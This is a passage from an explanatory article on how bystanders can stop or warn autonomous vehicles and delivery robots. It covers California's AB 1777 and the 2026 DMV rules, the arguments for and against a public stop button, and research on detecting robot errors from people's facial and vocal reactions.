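| Report a dangerous vehicle | Anyone, for example by calling 911 | These rules set no response time for the company |

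The definition of an emergency response official in the California Legislature's *California § 38751* (2024) "includes, but is not limited to" emergency dispatchers and peace officers. The list is open-ended, but an ordinary bystander is still not an official. The voice link is also meant for officials, so that those near the vehicle can talk to a remote operator. If the company fits an external button that anyone can press, a pedestrian may get an answer too, but the law does not entitle pedestrians to an answer.

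A bystander can reach the company indirectly, because dispatchers count as officials. The bystander can call 911 and describe the car, and the dispatcher can then contact the company. If the caller needs 50 seconds to get through and explain, the company takes the full 30 seconds to answer, and the operator needs another 20 to find the right car, the process takes 100 seconds. That is useful if a robotaxi is blocking a fire station or has stopped on someone's foot, because the harm continues until the car moves. It would not have helped in the seconds before either of the two collisions.

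An earlier draft of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, would have required manufacturers to display a working phone number on each vehicle. The number was for police, emergency responders and traffic officers, but anyone standing nearby could have read it. The August 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bil​l No. 1777* (2024), no longer contained that requirement, but it proposed a device that could communicate, from at least 50 feet in front of or behind the vehicle, that the car had been disabled and would stay put, that a remote operator was engaged, or that the car was following an official's direction. A person beside a stopped car lacks this information, and it is more useful to them than a marker lamp showing only that automation is on.

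That draft also required the remote operator to be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directed. Without those powers, a phone line would let bystanders do little more than complain. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) confirms the 30-second limit, access to manual override systems, and new licensing and training rules for remote staff. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that companies must also tell first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road.

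The order to leave an area, called an emergency geofencing message, applies to a whole fleet. An official identifies a place by an address, a junction or coordinates, and the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. This works well for keeping robotaxis away from a fire. But a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so the order is poorly suited to stopping one that is about to drive over a hose.

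Since 1 July 2026, the California Legislature's *California § 38752* (2024) has also allowed police to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law. Police can do this "upon observing an alleged violation", but it is unclear whether watching a bystander's video counts as observing it. A bystander cannot issue a notice. The notice is also fairly mild, since under the same section it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

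Critics have pointed out that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one to the DMV, according to Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers. The 2026 regulations partly fill this gap by letting the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. One notice may achieve little, but repeated notices for the same mistake could lead to limits on where the cars drive.

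The law also has gaps. Land Line reports that commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt from the voice-link rule, and the 2026 regulations opened California's roads to these lorries. The rules apply to road vehicles operating under DMV permits, so they probably do not cover a delivery robot on a pavement. The woman at the kerb would have fewer rights under them than a police officer beside a robotaxi, and the robot's maker would have fewer duties.

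### The case against a public stop button

Companies can reasonably refuse to let everyone stop their vehicles, because some people play pranks and others object to the vehicles altogether. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The power to stop a car can also make a passenger less safe. In 2024, men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo car to demand a passenger's phone number, and the car stayed where it was with her inside.

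However, these incidents also weaken the argument that withholding a button prevents abuse, because the men did not need one. Even a child can stop a delivery robot that stops for obstacles by standing in front of it. A button would mainly extend this ability to people who cannot block the robot or should not have to put themselves in its way. It would also work when the robot's sensors failed, which is when blocking it is most dangerous.

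The time a robot loses to pranks depends on what its stop button does. Suppose pranksters press the button five times during a 12-hour day. If each press pauses the robot for 20 seconds, it loses 100 seconds, or about 0.2% of the day. If it has to wait an average of five minutes after each press for remote staff to reset it, it loses 25 minutes, or 3.5%. A short pause that a bystander can extend by pressing again would therefore waste much less of the robot's time than an industrial emergency stop. It would also be less safe, because a robot with a persistent fault could set off again as soon as the person walked away. The robot could alert an operator at the first press and stay stopped after the second.

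Theft is a weaker objection to a stop button. Stopping a robot doesn't have to unlock its lid, and a thief can already approach it whenever it waits at a kerb. A false instruction to move would be more dangerous than a false instruction to stop, so it makes sense to let the public give only stop instructions. Orders to a whole fleet need even stronger protection. Under the August 2024 draft of AB 1777, officials would notify a company before they began sending geofencing messages, which would give the company a chance to check who they were.

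The hardest problem is that stopping can be unsafe. A robot that halts in the middle of a crossing may cause the collision the bystander wanted to prevent. An engineer could program it to stop at once on the pavement but to get off the road first if somebody presses the button during a crossing. This would work for most faults, but not for the one in Tallinn, where the fault was entering the road and finishing the crossing would have taken the robot into the bus's path. To choose the right response, the software would need to track the traffic accurately, and a bystander is most likely to press the button when it has failed to do so.

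No single rule removes this difficulty. A reasonable compromise for a slow delivery robot seems to be stopping immediately if it hasn't yet passed the kerb and getting help from a remote operator if it has. On a car in moving traffic, an external button that anyone could press would be hard to reach and dangerous to approach. The button makes more sense on a stationary car, because telling it to stay still is usually safe. Such a button might have helped during the Cruise car's brief stop, but only if someone within reach had suspected that the car would move.

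### Robots that detect errors from people's reactions

If a robot could recognise alarm in a bystander's face or voice, the bystander would not need to find a button. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), Stiber, Taylor and Huang trained software to detect a robot arm's mistakes from the facial reactions of the people working with it. The approach does not require a full description of the task, because the person judges when something is wrong.

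In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), Bremers, Parreira and colleagues used onlookers' reactions to detect failures. They showed 54 people 46 videos of humans and machines failing at tasks, and collected 2,452 webcam recordings of their reactions. A neural network trained on the recordings reached a precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) above 90% with some ways of labelling the data. The participants sat in front of a camera with little else to look at, which is a much easier setting than a street.

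The reactions in that experiment were also mostly to failures people could already see. To prevent harm, the robot has to detect alarm before the failure. Parreira and colleagues tested this in *"Bad Idea, Right?"* (2024), in which 30 people watched videos and judged whether the situation would turn out well or badly. Models that tried to predict those judgements from the participants' behaviour were right only about 50–60% of the time. Accuracy rose notably when the researchers left out people who hardly reacted, but such people may be the only ones near a robot on a pavement.

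Even a much better detector would have the same problem with rare faults as a human supervisor. Suppose it detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound manoeuvres. If one manoeuvre in 1,000 is faulty, only 0.9% of its alarms are correct, which means about 111 false alarms for each correct one. Requiring three bystanders to react would raise the share of correct alarms to 42% if their reactions were independent, but they may not be, because something unrelated to the robot, such as a barking dog, could make all three wince.

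False alarms matter less if the robot slows down or alerts an operator instead of stopping suddenly. Engineers could also limit the detector to situations where danger is already likely. Suppose there is a one in five chance that moving again after a collision would hurt somebody. The same detector's alarms would then be correct about 69% of the time, and a false one would keep the car still for a little longer. Shouting might be a better cue than faces in that situation, since a microphone can pick it up from people the cameras cannot see.

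Darkness, masks and a camera at knee height would make faces harder to read, and people looking at their phones would not react. People also differ in how they show alarm, so a system trained on one group may miss alarm in another. Continuously recording faces and voices would also raise privacy objections, including from people who never wanted to help the robot. In Tallinn, the software would have had to find a worried face in poor light, interpret it and brake within about two seconds. Reading the traffic light correctly would have prevented the collision far more easily.
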